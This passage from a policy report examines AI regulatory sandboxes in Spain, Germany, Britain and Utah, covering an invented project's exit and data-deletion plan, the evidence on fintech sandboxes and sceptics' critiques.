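The draft has no clause on ending the observers' access or dealing with what they copied. Article 78 of the Act obliges authorities to delete data they no longer need, but leaves open when that is. The invented parties settle it item by item in Annex A:

| Item | What happens to it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' logins and passes | The company cancels them and shows the case officer the updated access list | 7 July 2028 |
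| Transcripts | The company deletes them, with all backups, while the data protection official watches | Week 26 |
| Checkpoints | The company keeps the final model if it passes the tests for leaked caller details, and deletes the rest | Week 26 |
| Unused sealed calls | They stay with the ambulance services, which may need them for a later test | No deletion under the plan |
| The technical expert's own test questions | The authority keeps them and does not show them to the company | Until the company drops or withdraws the product |
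| Observers' notes and the shared record | The authority removes callers' details and keeps the rest | Until July 2031, when the company's insurance cover ends |

The expert's questions are worth keeping because the company has never seen them. If the company starts selling the tool, an inspector could use the questions to test whether an old fault has returned.

Deleting everything on the last day would be a mistake. Article 59 of the Act requires participants to keep logs of how they processed personal data for as long as they take part, unless other laws provide otherwise. A company that finished in July could delete its logs then and have no records to give a patient's lawyer in the autumn. The shared record, without callers' details, lets the parties reconstruct most of the events without keeping anyone's medical history.

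After the exit, the draft allows authorities to carry out "voluntary follow up activities" to assess whether participation was effective, to learn how to encourage AI innovation, or to gather material for the authority's annual report. These purposes do not include checking whether the company has repaired a known fault. That task falls to market surveillance, which starts only when the product is on sale. In the invented project, this could be more than a year after the exit, so the parties arrange a meeting in January 2029 at which the company reports on every fault that was still open in July.

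### Spain's first round

Spain was the first EU country to take an AI sandbox from applications to a closing ceremony. According to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), the government received 44 applications and selected 12 high-risk systems. It held the first meeting in April 2025 and awarded diplomas in June 2026 for the 11 systems that finished. The announcement does not explain why the twelfth did not finish.

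Participants received training and advice on the AI Act, analysed and adapted their systems, then checked them against the Act's requirements. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) describes the checks as simulated conformity assessments. They covered paperwork, such as risk management and the traceability of data, and performance, including error rates, robustness and bias between demographic groups. The systems came from six sectors, including employment, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Airbus and several much smaller firms took part. According to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025), the data protection agency, the central bank and the aviation safety agency were also involved.

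Officials had little chance to watch anyone build a model, because applicants needed a system advanced enough to go on the market during the sandbox or at its end (PwC, *Creación del Sandbox regulatorio de la Inteligencia Artificial*, 2023). The authority also lacked the powers in Article 57 of the AI Act when the scheme was set up. The scheme was based on a Spanish decree, *Real Decreto 817/2023* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023), issued seven months before the Act was adopted. The decree provided for testing compliance with the Commission's proposal for the Act.

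The main public product of Spain's sandbox is a set of 16 guides. Two are introductory, 13 explain technical requirements such as data governance and cybersecurity, and the last is a tool with checklists. They are not binding, and AESIA intends to update them as the law and official standards develop. For a small developer waiting for those standards, they are probably the most practical help any AI sandbox has produced. Spain's government also drew on the sandbox for an AI bill it approved in May 2026, which would let market surveillance and notifying authorities open further sandboxes in their own sectors. Authorities that protect fundamental rights would have to take part.

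Finding out what changed in the 11 systems is much harder. The ministry reports that companies adapted them but does not list the changes, and AESIA names the types of test without giving scores. The number of companies is also unclear. The closing announcement attributes the 44 applications to 18 small and medium-sized firms and six start-ups, but Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) had used the same figures for the companies expected to take part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the sandbox found a dangerous fault or mostly improved documentation.

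### Germany's two early projects

Germany's simulation involved two companies developing medical devices. Both products were at an early stage, whereas Spain had avoided early-stage products. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), neither company had test data it could lawfully use, so no technical testing took place during the roughly five-month sandbox phase. Officials and companies worked instead on how the AI Act, the medical device rules and the GDPR overlap. Both companies completed the simulation and received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

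This result matters to an authority that wants to observe training, because a company may apply with a good idea and a training plan and then spend the whole sandbox trying to obtain data. The report on the simulation recommends that authorities check whether suitable data exist before admitting a project. The invented company meets that condition because it applied together with the ambulance services, which hold the calls.

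The report also recommends a maturity model, which would match the authority's demands to the product's stage of development. It suggests that a sandbox could deal with one product at different stages, for example with a feasibility study at the start and a technical check just before completion. But it also advises authorities to look for software that they can test and the company can still change, which rules out both a bare idea and a finished product. A training run with weekly checkpoints would fit well, since there is a new checkpoint to test each week and the design can still change.

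The simulation produced a public account of how the rules for medical AI fit together, but no evidence that either device became safer. The organisers also did not resolve how an official who has seen one company's technical data can later advise its competitor fairly.

### Medical and financial AI in Britain

The MHRA chose five products for the pilot of its AI Airlock in December 2024 and seven more for a second round in the autumn of 2025. One of the first five, from Philips, drafts the conclusions of radiologists' reports. Another, from Automedica, answers clinicians' questions from official treatment guidelines, which should make it less likely to invent an answer. The MHRA and the manufacturers used these cases to examine how to test products that generate text, since there is seldom a single right answer to compare the text with.

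Much of the pilot took place in simulations, so the regulator could examine mistakes without exposing patients to them. It observed tests of existing products rather than the training of the underlying models. No rule changed as a direct result. The MHRA intended the findings to inform the expert commission on medical AI, but specific recommendations are hard to trace to specific products. Arnold & Porter report that the expansion now under way also involves the National Health Service.

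In December 2025 the FCA named seven firms for the first group of its AI Live Testing, including the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA and a technical partner, Advai, discuss with each firm how to test its system and monitor it in use. The FCA deliberately gets involved late in development. It planned to publish an evaluation after the first year. It has said it does not intend to write special rules for AI, so any lessons are likely to appear as guidance. The number of firms that had completed their tests would be a poor measure of how well the systems treated customers.

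### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. State rules normally let only licensed professionals make that decision. The pilot excludes controlled drugs such as opioids, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may issue further renewals in that class on its own.

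This is a sensible way to relax supervision in steps, and the 250 checks give the state real evidence. But even if the doctors find no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Whether that is acceptable depends on the mistakes, since renewing a harmless skin cream too early matters far less than missing a dangerous combination of heart drugs. The state should therefore keep sampling after the first 250.

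Utah observes a product's decisions, and the pilot's design does not require the state to observe training. The scheme has influenced legislation more than the European ones have. In its first year, the state's AI office studied mental health chatbots and made its first agreement, with a company called ElizaChat. In 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts the sale of users' health information.

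### What the study of financial sandboxes measured

The funding claims for the FCA's older, financial sandbox come from *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche. The paper found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than comparable firms that had not entered, and were about 50% more likely to raise any capital. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

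The FCA received 146 applications for its first two groups and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test. It selected firms for genuine innovation, benefit to consumers and readiness to test, and investors look for much the same qualities. If the selected firms would have raised 15% more than others anyway, a plain comparison would show the same gap even if the sandbox had no effect.

The economists partly addressed this problem by comparing firms already in the sandbox with firms that entered in later groups. This is fairer than comparing them with firms the FCA would have rejected. Timing could still bias the result, because a firm may apply just when its product is ready and it is about to look for investors. The study is good evidence that the sandbox helped firms raise money, though the exact size of the effect is less certain.

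Even a precise estimate would not show that the products were safe, because investors pay for expected profit, and a lender that misleads its customers can be profitable for years. The researchers did not measure customers' losses or complaints. Part of the effect may also come from investors who mistake admission to the sandbox for official approval.

### The sceptics' case

Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) argues that a scheme that exists in law but lacks the capacity to operate cannot deliver the competitiveness politicians expect from it. The small scale of the sandboxes supports this argument. Spain's round, the German simulation, the two Airlock rounds and the FCA's first group total 33 projects, while the AI Act covers thousands of products. The 11 systems that finished in Spain may also have come from unusually well-organised companies.

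There is also little published evidence, and most of it comes from the organisers. A ministry that runs a sandbox has little reason to publicise a project that went badly, and companies can usually keep their results private. None of these schemes has shown that its participants' products cause fewer accidents than similar products developed outside it.

Most of the systems were also close to completion. Only the German projects were clearly at an early stage, and they had nothing to test. There is no public sign that officials in any of the 33 projects followed a training run from one checkpoint to the next. The weekly tests, alarm thresholds and restart rules in the invented plan therefore come from drug trials, banking and private evaluations of AI companies, and no sandbox has yet tried them together.

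A regulator can learn more from a few cases than the sceptics think, though they are right about safety. Spain drew on only 12 systems to write guides that any developer can use. Germany learned from just two that early applicants may lack lawful test data, which is better to discover before admitting fifty.

To produce better evidence, authorities would need to count different things, namely the faults that observers found before release, the share of those faults the company had already found itself, and the incidents after the product went on sale. The adopted preamble, in Europalov, provides for the Board and the Commission to evaluate the sandboxes together, possibly through an independent body. The Brussels Times reports that the member states encouraged joint guidance on evaluation in their recommendation of December 2026.

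A fair comparison needs companies that stayed outside the sandbox. When more suitable projects apply than an authority can admit, it could choose among them by lottery and follow both groups for two years. This would remove the selection problem that complicates the FCA study. With a dozen projects in each group, only a very large difference would be detectable, so several countries would have to pool their results. The companies that were not chosen would also have to agree to report their incidents without getting anything in return.
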